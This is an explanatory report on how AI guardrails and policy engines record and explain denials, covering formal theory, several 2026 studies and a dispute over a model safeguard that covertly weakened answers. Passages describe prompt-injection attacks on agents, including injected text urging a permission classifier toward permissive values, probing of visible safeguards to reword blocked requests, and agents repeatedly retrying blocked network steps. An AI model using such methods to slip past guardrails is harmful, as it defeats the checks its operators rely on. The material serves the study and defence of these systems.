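Arunkumar V uses a mathematical result to predict when acting on a correct explanation will not reverse a decision. An explanation can lead to a reversal only if it cites at least one fact from every minimal sufficient reason for the decision. A set of facts that does this is called a hitting set.

If an explanation cites no fact from one of the reasons, the person can change everything it cites and that reason will still be intact, which by definition guarantees a denial. If the explanation cites a fact from every reason, the facts it leaves out don't contain a whole reason. They therefore can't guarantee a denial, so some change to the cited facts will get the request allowed.

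Because the person's goal has to stay fixed, the theorem first removes from every reason the facts that define what the person is asking for, and keeps only the smallest sets that remain. If Δ is the set of cited facts that the person may change, and R₁ to Rₙ are the remaining reasons, the explanation has recourse validity exactly when:

Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to n

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) had already proved this result for the predictions of machine-learning models in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, building on Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. They showed that the smallest sets of facts whose change can alter a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the reasons for it, and that the reverse also holds. Someone who knows all the reasons can therefore work out all the smallest repairs, and vice versa. Arunkumar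 V adds the restriction to a fixed goal and claims no new theory.

Consider the email first under two separate bans. One forbids mail to outside addresses, and the other forbids mailing confidential files. Leave the goal open for now, so that the user may change the recipient. The minimal sufficient reasons are:

R₁ = {outside address}  
R₂ = {confidential file}

The two rules depend on different facts, one on the address and the other on the file, so an explanation of the block has to cite both. An explanation that cites only the address is true, but a user who then sends the price list to a colleague instead will be blocked by the ban on confidential files. If the explanation cites only the file, a user who sends a different file to the same address will also be blocked.

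Now replace these bans with two that share a fact. Rule 12 forbids sending confidential files to outside addresses, and a new rule forbids sending confidential files unencrypted. The agent's email is unencrypted, so both fire:

R₁ = {confidential file, outside address}  
R₂ = {confidential file, no encryption}

An explanation that cites only the file now works, because a public version of the price list satisfies both rules. The table compares the two policies:

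| Facts cited | Can acting on them help under the separate bans? | Can it help under the bans that share a fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside address | No | No |
| Confidential file | No | Yes |
| Outside address and confidential file | Yes | Yes |
| Outside address and no encryption | No | Yes |

In the second policy, neither rule passes the but-for test, because if one were removed, the other would still deny the request. The file's confidentiality does pass, because without it neither rule would apply. An engineer looking at the rules therefore finds the denial overdetermined, although the user looking at the facts faces only one obstacle. A record that lists two independent rules as denying the request and a record that lists the file's confidentiality as the cause can both be true.

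Both cases change if the email has to reach the supplier, because the user can then no longer change the outside address. Under the separate bans, that address alone guarantees a denial, so no explanation can show the user how to get the email allowed, and Arunkumar V leaves recourse validity undefined for such cases. The useful message would be that this policy blocks every email to the supplier and that the user needs an exception. Under the bans that share a fact, removing the address from R₁ leaves {confidential file}. R₂ contains that set, so R₂ drops out. The missing encryption is part of why R₂ fired, but the email would still be blocked if the user encrypted it.

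Fixing the goal can also create a problem. One of the policies Arunkumar V examined stops people from creating software containers with special privileges. Every violation requires that the request not be an update to an existing container. If the goal is open, changing the request to an update therefore reverses any denial. If the goal is to create a container, that change doesn't help, and addressing a single reason is never enough to reverse a denial that has two or more.

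An explanation meets this criterion if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't say what to change them to. Citing more facts makes the criterion easier to meet, and an explanation that cites every fact the person may change will always pass unless no change could help. Arunkumar V therefore also measures precision, the share of cited facts that belong to some reason.

The result depends only on the policy, so someone can check how often single reasons fail before any language model writes an explanation. Arunkumar V did this for simplified versions of seven rule systems by listing every possible request. In six of them, 95 to 100% of the denials with two or more reasons had no correct reason that was enough on its own. In the seventh, an example policy for the code-sharing site GitHub, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, and each one was enough on its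 own. The language models' explanations mostly followed this pattern.

Overlapping grounds are very common in the benefit rules. In the version of the US student-aid rules, 3,246 of the 3,428 denials had at least two reasons. These figures count possible combinations of facts, weighted equally, so they don't show how many real applicants are in this position. But they suggest that a form with space for only one reason is a poor fit for such rules. When facts that applicants cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship, are also held fixed, 45 to 86% of the denials with several reasons in the three benefit systems had no remedy.

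### How an ordered list hides rules

In a first-match list, the rules after the deciding one leave no trace. *MetaPermit* has such a list. A language model first describes each proposed tool call by choosing values for five attributes, such as whether the tool serves the user's request and whether the arguments do. Fixed rules then decide in this order:

| Rule | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
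| R1 | The user asked for no action | Deny |
| R2 | The request is incomprehensible | Deny |
| R3 | The tool does not serve the request | Deny |
| R4 | The arguments do not fit the request | Deny |
| R5 | The request is ambiguous and the risk is high | Deny |
| R6 | The tool is helpful but not essential, and the risk is high | Deny |
| R7 | The risk is low | Allow |
| R8 | The request is clear and the tool is necessary | Allow |
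| R9 | Anything else | Deny |

Suppose an attacker's text leads the agent to call the wrong tool with the wrong arguments. R3 stops the call, so R4 never appears in the record. Because both rules deny, swapping them would leave every verdict the same but change the recorded reason for this call. The recorded reason therefore depends on a choice of rule order that doesn't affect what the system blocks.

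Counting only the deciding rules can badly distort statistics about which rules matter. In one experiment, researchers gave the language model 95 malicious calls directly, with an injected text that revealed the attributes and asked for permissive values. The tool attribute still had a blocking value in 94 cases, and the arguments attribute had one in all 95. At least 94 calls therefore failed both checks, and R4, the check on arguments, could have been the first match in at most one. An engineer who looked only at the deciding rules might conclude that R4 was nearly useless, although it would have caught every call.

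R4 can also decide a case without being necessary for the verdict. In the banking example, the request is clear, the risk is high and the tool is the right one, but the recipient is the attacker, so R4 denies the transfer. Without R4, the call would still not meet the conditions for R7 or R8, because both, as the paper lists them, require suitable arguments, and R9 would deny it by default. But the agent would not receive the explanation that the recipient doesn't fit the request, so R4 is a but-for cause of the explanation, though not of the denial.

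Sometimes the first rule to match is a misleading reason for a block. If the software can't read the language model's output, it substitutes restrictive values, including one that marks the user's request as "incomprehensible". R2 is then the first rule to match. Someone reading a record that contained only the rule would conclude that the user's request made no sense, when the actual cause was a malformed answer from the model.

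The grounds for a verdict can change even when the verdict stays the same. In a test of 50 queries, each run 20 times, all five attributes stayed the same across runs for only 6% of the queries, while the final verdict stayed the same for 42%. Among the 47 queries whose attributes varied, 18 always got the same verdict. Repeating a request could therefore produce the same denial with a different rule in the record. This can happen even though the policy is deterministic, because the language model first chooses the attribute values to which the policy is applied.

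### Scores with no single cause

Some guardrails add up several signs of risk instead of applying separate rules. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, describe a policy layer that rates the risk of the tool, the arguments and the context, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results:

R = wₜ · r(tool) + wₐ · r(arguments) + w꜀ · r(context)

If the score R is at or above a threshold, a person has to approve the call. The score alone does not deny the call. If the person refuses, the refusal is a further cause, and the software returns a different error than it does for a denial by policy.

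A term was necessary if setting its contribution to zero brings the total below the threshold. In an invented example, the tool contributes 0.3, the arguments 0.3 and the context 0.2, for a total of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, each term was necessary, because removing the context leaves 0.6 and removing either of the others leaves 0.5. If the threshold were 0.5 instead, none would be necessary, because the total would still reach it after any one removal.

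| Threshold | Smallest sets that reach it | Necessary terms | Responsibility of tool, arguments and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | All three together | All three | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | Any two | None | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 0.3 | The tool alone; the arguments alone | None | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The degrees of responsibility add up to 3 in the first row, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third, so they are not percentages of a single cause. Simple shares of the score do add up to 100%, with 37.5% each for the tool and the arguments and 25% for the context. These shares describe how the total was made up, but they don't explain why it was enough to reach the threshold, because they are the same in every row even though the context was necessary at a threshold of 0.7 and could make no difference at 0.3.

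The hitting-set result also applies here. At a threshold of 0.7, the only minimal sufficient reason contains all three terms, so an explanation that cites any one of them could help. At 0.5, each pair of terms is a minimal sufficient reason, so an explanation has to cite two.

Whether a term is necessary can depend on small details of the definition. At a threshold of 0.5, removing the tool leaves exactly 0.5, which still requires approval because the formula uses "at or above". If it used "above", the tool and the arguments would each become necessary. The test also assumes that a term can fall to zero. If a safer tool reduced the tool's contribution only from 0.3 to 0.25, the total would be 0.75, and approval would still be required even at a threshold of 0.7.

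A rule and a score can also overlap. In Sigdel and Baral's sample log entry, a call to overwrite a settings file needs approval. The entry cites a rule about overwriting and gives a risk score of 0.71, but it omits the threshold and the three contributions to the score, so a reader can't tell whether the score alone would have required approval. The entry also advises using a path inside the workspace and asking for approval. Only asking for approval could help, because the matching sample request already uses a path inside the workspace.

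### Choosing a primary rule in advance

Statistics and short messages often need a single reason, even when the analysis gives several. Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RUNTIMETICKETS*, choose that reason with a procedure they fixed beforehand. Their system checks what an agent sends over the network while it uses a third-party "Skill", a package of instructions and scripts. The host, which runs the agent, has a general grant that lists the recipients it accepts, and a budget. For each task, a "ticket" narrows the grant to what that task needs. The ticket's rules cover the recipient, the content and the total amount sent.

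The system's raw log gives the same reason whether the host never accepted a recipient or the ticket merely left it out. Gao and colleagues therefore recompute the reason for each refusal in two steps:

1. They find the layer. If the send was outside the host's grant, that is the reason. If it was over the host's budget, the budget is. Otherwise a ticket rule is responsible.
2. Within the ticket, they ignore the content rule and check whether another rule would still refuse the send. If so, they name the first such rule in a fixed order. If not, they name the content rule.

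Suppose an agent has already sent everything the task requires and then tries to send a file with the wrong content to the right recipient. Both the content rule and the limit on the amount block it. Without the content rule, the limit would still block the send, so the limit would become the primary rule.

The procedure gave every refusal a reason. There were 1,473 in the main tests, and the labels do not all mean the same thing:

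| Assigned reason | Refusals | What follows from the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the host's grant | 798 | The ticket would have refused these too |
| Host's budget | 0 | |
| Ticket: recipient not selected for this task | 206 | The host's own limits would have allowed these; the content may also have been wrong |
| Ticket: content invalid or unreadable | 396 | The host's own limits and the other ticket rules would have allowed these |
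| Ticket: amount over the limit | 73 | The host's own limits would have allowed these; the content may also have been wrong |

The 675 refusals assigned to the ticket pass the but-for test for that layer, because the host's grant and budget alone would have allowed the sends. That assignment is therefore a fact about the system. Assigning 798 refusals to the host's grant is a convention, because either layer would have refused those sends. A ticket can only narrow the grant, so any recipient outside the grant is also outside the ticket. The convention is sensible for measuring what the tickets added, but it does not show that the tickets would have missed 798 sends.

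The 396 refusals assigned to the content rule also pass the but-for test within the ticket, because the procedure assigns a refusal to that rule only when no other ticket rule would refuse. The other 279 refusals may include sends that also failed the content rule. A procedure that gave the content rule priority could therefore assign it between 396 and 675 refusals without changing what the system blocked.

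Setting the procedure in advance makes it harder for a company to choose a convenient reason afterwards. In the email example, rule 12 protects confidential information and rule 15 protects the company's commercial interests. A company that picked between them case by case could report every overlapping block as a data-protection measure. Under a fixed order such as "lowest rule number first", it would also record rule 12 every time, so the company should publish the order and count overlapping blocks separately.

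Anyone with the policy and the request can check which rules fired and whether removing one of them would have changed the verdict. If rules 12 and 15 were each sufficient to block the request, these checks cannot establish which one was "the" cause. A record that names a primary rule should therefore identify the procedure used to choose it and list the other rules that would have blocked the request, so that a later reader can apply a different procedure to the same facts.

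## Experiments on finding and explaining the deciding rule

A policy engine can list the rules that fired because its rules are code. Many guardrails instead use a language model to judge which plain-English rules a conversation breaks. The model's list can contain errors, so a record based on it can be wrong even before anyone chooses a primary rule.

### Naming the broken rules

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, measured how often such lists are right. They used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, with three policies for each, and asked other models to list every rule that the conversation violated. The policies come in three levels of difficulty:

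- **Independent rules**, about 16 per policy. Some are "decisive", which means the conversation contains enough evidence to settle whether it breaks them. Others are distractors on the same topic that nothing in the conversation triggers.
- **Linked rules**, about 29 per policy. Exceptions can waive another rule, and conditional rules can add a requirement in certain circumstances.
- **Invented concepts**, about 33 rules per policy. The structure is the same, but the rules use fictional terms, so a model has to learn their meaning from the policy itself.

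For the price-list email, rule 12 might exempt suppliers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a conditional rule might require encryption for any file containing prices. A model would have to check both circumstances before listing the broken rules.

The average conversation violates between five and seven rules. In this table, an answer counts as correct only if it contains all of them and no others:

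| Model and method | Independent rules | Linked rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy at once | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

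The paper calls GPT-5.5 the best model because it has the highest average on a measure that also credits near misses. Claude Opus 4.7 did better on exact answers at the first and third levels.

A list that fails the exact-match test can still be mostly right. Of the rules that appeared in either GPT-5.5's lists or the correct ones, 10.3% appeared in only one of the two at the first level, 15.3% at the second and 30.8% at the third. The test did not measure whether GPT-5.5 could name a single deciding rule, which may be easier than listing the full set.

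GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, OpenAI's model for applying custom policies, improved from 2.0% to 42.3% on linked rules when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy. It could therefore judge many of the rules but could not work through a whole policy unaided. Checking the rules separately takes more computation, and someone first has to work out which rules affect one another.

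The kind of mistake also changed with the level. With independent rules, decisive rules often accounted for more than 90% of a model's errors. Models often failed by matching a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. With linked rules, exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models. Models often took one phrase as proof that an exception applied and missed other details that ruled it out. In the email example, a model might see the words "confidentiality agreement" and waive rule 12, although the supplier had only promised to sign one. With invented concepts, conditional rules caused a growing share of the errors, especially in weaker models.

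An error about an exception can put two mistakes in a record, because the model may cite an exception that did not apply and omit the base rule that did. An engineer cannot find the cause from a log that contains only the final list. If the log also contained the model's decision on whether each exception applied, the engineer could see where the reasoning went wrong.

Part of the fall in scores may come from the way Zhang and colleagues built the test. A different language model wrote the policies at each level, so the levels may differ in clarity as well as in difficulty. The labels treated as correct come from a majority vote of three language models. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the results in random samples, but even rare errors matter for exact matches. If 1% of the labels were wrong and the errors were independent, about 28% of policies with 33 rules would contain at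 least one wrong label, and a model that answered perfectly would lose the point for each of those policies. The scores also leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of the total for GPT-5.5.

### Whether an explanation helps the person denied

A model given the decision and the rules can still explain the decision poorly. Arunkumar V tested this with 420 denials from the seven simplified rule systems, half with a single reason and half with several. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations after receiving the request, the decision and, in most tests, the policy. The standard prompt specified two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model then listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the denial.

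The experiment compared this result with the more usual check of whether an explanation cites a true reason. The comparison used AUROC, which here is the probability that the check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen explanation that could help than to a randomly chosen one that could not, counting ties as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the 11 smallest models, the check's AUROC was 0.93 on denials with one reason and 0.49 on denials with several.

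In the public-housing case, the explanation that cites only the assets passes the check for truth but can't help the family. Of the 17,859 explanations that stated at least one reason in full, 37% were ones the person could have followed and still been denied. When a decision had several reasons, the check worked well only for the GitHub policy, where it reached 0.78 and the reasons share a fact.

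Having a second model review the explanations helps only if it is asked the right question. GPT-6 Luna rated 84% of a sample at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, but these ratings poorly predicted which explanations could help (AUROC 0.62). Asked whether changing exactly the cited facts would get the request allowed, it reached an AUROC of 0.97. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached only 0.67 on that question, so a company would have to test its reviewer before relying on it.

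The leading commercial models gave explanations that could help in 92 to 99% of the denials with several reasons, while the smallest models did so in 23 to 70%. Every group did worse as the number of reasons grew. With four or more reasons, the leading models averaged 84%, and the weakest of them scored 76%. More computation before answering helped some of these models. At a high effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76 to 93% on these hardest cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

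Arunkumar V also tried several changes to the prompt:

| Change | Effect on how often the explanation could help |
|---|---|
| Ask what the person should change | Between 6 points worse and 2 points better in three small models |
| Lift the limit of two to four sentences | 10 to 25 points better in three small models |
| Ask for every rule that caused the denial | 14 to 61 points better in the 14 open models with room to improve; at most 5 points in the leading models |
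| Supply every reason, computed from the policy | An average of 95% in three small models |

When asked for every rule, the smallest models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11, a larger share of the cited facts belonged to no reason. Supplying the computed reasons avoids most of this problem because the model no longer has to find them. But this requires access to the decision function, which a company has for its own rules but not for a provider's classifier.

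A model does much worse when it learns only that a request failed. Without the policy text, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97% to 58% overall, and from 100% to 15% on the public-housing cases. An agent that relays a bare denial to its user and adds its own explanation may therefore get the reason wrong.

These percentages also come from a lenient test, because an explanation does not have to say how the facts should change. When three small models had to say what to change, 81 to 86% of their explanations gave a specific change that the program could test, but making exactly that change reversed the denial in only 17 to 21% of cases.

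The study's only author also labeled the 200 explanations used to check the software that extracted the cited facts. The author's labels and the software led to the same verdict on 95% of these explanations. No human applicants took part, and the "readers" in one supplementary test were language models. The results therefore show whether an explanation contains what a person would need, but not whether people would understand it or act on it.

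### Scoring the record separately from the block

An explanation written after a decision depends on what the system recorded at the time. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested whether systems that stop an attack also leave an adequate record of it. The test has 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks for agents that connect to their tools in the style of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard.

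Liu first checked whether the forbidden effect had happened, such as a file being overwritten, and then scored the log separately. An adequate record of a permission decision had to identify the requester, the operation, the resource, the decision and the reason. It also had to belong to the attempt being scored, so an entry about an earlier call did not count. If the system rejected a message before identifying the sender, the entry had to mark the identity as unavailable rather than use a placeholder name.

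| Setup | Attacks prevented | Attacks with an adequate record | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Connection checks, with an operator who approves requests | 7 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection checks, with an operator who declines risky requests | 14 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
| HCP, Liu's own control system | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
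| A separate gateway with the same checks | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

In the second setup, at least eight of the 14 adequate records describe attacks that succeeded. In the same setup, an attacker tried to use a revoked permission, and the system returned an empty response. The protected content stayed safe, but the log did not contain enough information to explain why. Counting only logged denials as failed attacks would have misclassified this one as successful.

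Liu also removed 16 mechanisms from copies of HCP, one at a time, and reran the tests. This applies the but-for test to working software. Six more attacks succeeded without the check that matches requests to permissions. Removing the logging let no additional attacks succeed, which confirms that it did not help stop them.

Removing any one of six other checks also let no additional attack through, because none of the 18 scripted attacks depended on the missing check. Separate tests aimed at each missing check did give a different result, so these checks were not redundant. A company could similarly delete rules it needs if it removed every rule with no unique blocks in last month's log.

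Another part of the study shows why denials should not be treated as attacks. Liu gave three live models tasks that contained planted instructions from an attacker. None of the models tried to carry out the attacker's goal, yet the two control systems denied 98 and 93 attempts to change data. The test permitted only the changes in a reference solution, and the agents had departed from it on their own. A report that counted every denial as a stopped attack would have listed 191 stopped attacks when there were none. An accurate reason code for these denials would be "outside the granted permissions" rather than "attack blocked".

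Liu designed the attacks, the scoring and both of the systems that scored 18 out of 18, so the perfect scores show mainly that the systems met their own specification. The logs were also held in memory without protection against tampering. Keeping the two scores separate is the more useful result, because other testers can do the same with any system.

### Two rules that each fired 416 times

Companies often count how many times each rule fired to see which ones matter. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, published such counts for an agent that works with medical records. They used language models to translate an 88-rule policy from English into Cedar rules. They then ran recordings of the agent's past actions through the rules. These were the five prohibitions that fired most often:

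| Rule | Times fired | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's identity before changing a record | 416 | Written policy |
| Obtain confirmation before changing a record | 416 | Written policy |
| Stop after a tool error | 346 | Written policy |
| Limit on the priority of a service request | 280 | Software interface |
| Look up the patient before changing a record | 175 | Software interface |

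The two rules at the top each fired on 416 requests, and the equal counts and the published code together show that these were the same requests. Both rules cover the same four tools and check the same yes-or-no value, which records whether the confirmation procedure is complete. The identity rule fires only if the value is "no", while the confirmation rule fires if it is "no" or missing. Every request that triggers the identity rule therefore also triggers the confirmation rule, and because the counts are equal, the confirmation rule fired on no other requests.

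If A is the set of requests on which the identity rule fired and B is the set for the confirmation rule, then:

A ⊆ B and |A| = |B| = 416, so A = B

If the published code is the version that produced the counts, the two rules fired together every time. Deleting only one of them would not have released any request, so neither can have a degree of responsibility above 1/2 for any of these denials. Adding their counts together would give 832 denials from at most 416 denied requests.

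The shared value also makes the reason unclear. The written policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm the change, and the value becomes "yes" only when both have happened. If the agent restated the identity but the user never replied, both rules fire, and the record appears to show two failures when there was only one. The system also tracks each step separately, so the rules could have used those values to record which step was missing.

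Across all the prohibitions, 1,841 of the 2,758 firings came from the written policy. The other 917, about a third, came from limits in the software interface the agent uses to reach the records, such as a required date field. Mondl and colleagues could separate the two because they labeled every rule with its source. Names alone would not have been enough, because the rule about looking up the patient has "2_1" in its name, like a section of the written policy, but its source label points to a line of the interface's code. An administrator who relied on the name might rewrite section 2.1 and find that the interface still rejected the request.

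The counts are a poor guide to what would happen in a live hospital system, because the agent in a recording continues as it originally did even after a step that the rules would have blocked. With live enforcement, it might have asked for confirmation and then succeeded. On ordinary tasks with one version of the tools, the rules blocked 79 of the 84 runs that tried to change a record. The researchers treat this as evidence of how much of the policy the rules enforce. They did not measure whether the agent could still do useful work or whether a clinician would have agreed with the blocks.

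### Separating the policy from other causes of failure

An agent may fail under a strict policy because of the policy itself, because the model's provider intervened, or because the test is faulty. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Permission Denied*. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, with three attempts at each task under each of three policies. One policy imposed no restrictions, and the strictest limited network access, protected system files and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so an agent that hit one received only an ordinary software error.

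The researchers checked whether each task was possible under the strictest policy and found seven that were not, because the policy forbade something the task required. They also found five automatic graders that required an incidental detail, such as one exact location for a program. Correcting the grader for one of these tasks raised that task's success rate under the strictest policy from 0 to 80.6%. Before the correction, anyone summarizing the results would have blamed the policy for dozens of failures that had not happened.

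Providers' safety systems affected 98 of the more than 9,600 attempts in the main comparison, and only five of the 12 agents. They lowered no agent's success rate by more than 2.2 percentage points. These interventions did not become more common as the policy grew stricter, so they can't explain the extra failures under the strict policy. Davidovich and colleagues kept the affected attempts in the results but documented them separately. Without that documentation, some failures caused by a provider's classifier would have looked like failures of the agent or of the company's own restrictions.

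Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered 29.9% of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5 because Fable 5's classifiers had flagged them. The results reported for Fable 5 therefore come from both models, even where no provider ended the attempt.

On the 82 tasks that were possible under the strictest policy, the average success rate fell from 72.5% without restrictions to 65.1% with them. Most of the fall came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the policy, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. This is good evidence that the policy caused the additional failures as a group, but it doesn't identify the cause of any one failure, because the agents also failed more than a quarter of the time without restrictions.

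The final status of a run would rarely show that the policy was involved. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts, and 37% were wrong answers given in time. Agents almost never stopped early. A log entry of "timed out" could be true even though the agent had spent most of its time looking for an alternative to a step the policy had blocked.

Counting denials doesn't solve this problem. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 attempts with complete logs contained at least one denial. Network restrictions accounted for 90.5% of all denials, largely because agents kept trying. Attempts that met a network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while those that met a block on administrator rights averaged 1.4 denials of that kind. The number of attempts affected is a fairer measure of how often a restriction mattered. The gap was much smaller by that measure, with network restrictions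 affecting 500 attempts and restrictions on administrator rights affecting 283.

The study used one set of tasks and three attempts per combination, which is too few to rank agents whose results are close. Accomplish AI funded the study and employs its authors.

### Reasons that models give when they refuse

Where the model itself is the deciding layer, its own words may be the only reason on record. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified those words. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases, the model replied without doing what the user had asked, and the researchers sorted these refusals by the reason given:

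| Reason in the reply | Meaning | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% |
| None | The model declines without a substantive reason | 23% |
| Policy | The model's rules or guidelines do not allow it | 6% |
| Capacity | The model is unable to do it | 1% |

The reason a model gives may not be the real one. A developer may train a model to refuse a type of request because company policy prohibits it, and the model may then tell users the request is unethical. If a company assigned reason codes based on the wording of these refusals, it would record only 6% of them as due to policy. That figure would reflect the models' style and wouldn't show how often the developer's policy was responsible.

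The wording of refusals also varies widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its own. A company that switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 would see a rise in "ethics" entries, even if both models had refused the same requests.

In another 2% of cases, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request. Li and colleagues left these out of the classification because the model had written no reply. This is reasonable for a study of language, but it excludes the cases where it was clearest which layer had made the decision.

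GPT-5.5 did most of the sorting. On a sample of 77 refusals, it chose the same reason as the human coders 72 times. All the requests were harmful, so the percentages may not hold for harmless requests that a model refuses by mistake.

Li and colleagues did not ask users what they thought of the refusals, but they cite two studies of how people react to refusals. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that people viewed a direct refusal without an explanation more negatively than a reply that gave safe general information and withheld the dangerous details. As described, neither comparison isolates the effect of stating a reason, because the preferred replies also gave people some of the help they wanted.

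## Visible and invisible safeguards in deployed products

People outside a company usually can't read its decision records. They see the answer, and sometimes a notice or a field in the response. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with one safeguard designed to leave no visible sign of its use. The company abandoned that design within two days, after researchers objected.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

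Fable 5 went on general release on June 9 with safeguards for four kinds of request. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described three: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and "distillation", which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. If a classifier flagged such a request, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would be told. The fourth safeguard, which covered the development of frontier AI models, appeared only in the 319-page system card.

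The blog post *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording in long quotations. The safeguard targeted work such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively, without the user knowing, rather than hand them to another model. According to the card, Anthropic could do this by modifying the prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or fine-tuning a small set of the model's parameters.

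| Request flagged for | At launch on June 9 | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Same |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Same |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Same |
| Frontier AI development | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer, without notice | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |

Some news reports were imprecise about the last row. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that someone using Fable 5 to build an AI would have been moved to a less capable model, which describes the replacement safeguard rather than the original. The difference matters to anyone checking old logs, because a fallback leaves a different model's name, while a weakened answer still came from Fable 5 and would presumably have carried its name.

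Criticism began within hours of the release. On June 10, Anthropic apologized and told reporters it would make the safeguard visible. Its developer account added that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that programs calling the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. The government order of June 12 took Fable 5 offline until July 1, so outsiders had very little time to observe the new version before the suspension.

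Anthropic also rewrote its *System Card* (2026). Since June 11, the card has described the visible version of the safeguard, though its cover is still dated June 9. A changelog discloses the change, but a reader who skips it could cite the card as evidence that the safeguard was visible on June 9.

A later section of the card still confirms that the original safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it was running. It also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, with signs of apparent distress in the model. According to Anthropic, the launched version did not increase that apparent distress. The section gives no separate result for the reasoning failures, which would have mattered more to a user trying to work out why an answer was bad.

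### The argument over hiding it

A notice, like a precise reason code, can help an attacker reword a request until it passes. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to withstand this probing and take time to get right. Anthropic said hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives, but it now considers that the wrong tradeoff.

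The claim that invisible safeguards can have narrower targets is plausible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the company's cybersecurity classifiers, a band of requests that they block even though the company knows they are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the limit then reaches only harmless material. A safeguard that attackers can't easily probe needs a smaller margin.

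Nobody has published the figures that would test this. When Anthropic announced the reversal, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The original card estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the revised description gives no estimate for the visible one. However, Anthropic's current billing rules are based on a finding of few false positives in the `frontier_llm` category. This suggests that a visible safeguard can also be precise, at least after some months of refinement. The remaining argument, from speed, was about the launch date.

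The reversal added a notice but left the restriction in place, so it addressed only one of the critics' two complaints. Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, also objected to the restriction, arguing that concentrating these capabilities slows science.

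Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's position, and mainly criticizes the hidden one. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* similarly concludes that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, but that hiding the filter was a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

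An example with invented numbers illustrates the complaint about concealment. Suppose the safeguard weakens 50 of every 1,000 answers about training large models, and 30 of those 50 fail. Of the other 950, 95 fail for ordinary reasons. When a researcher gets a failed answer, there is then a 24% chance (30 out of 125) that Anthropic caused the failure on purpose. The researcher can't tell which failures those are, and so can't decide whether to correct the prompt, try another model or abandon the idea.

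Researchers outside the restricted field have the same difficulty if they don't know where its boundary is. They could learn from the general warning in the system card that some answers were weakened, but not whether a particular answer was. The warning also gave anyone the safeguard was meant to hinder a reason to check Fable 5's answers against another model's. Publishing it was still better than silence, because the critics learned of the practice from it.

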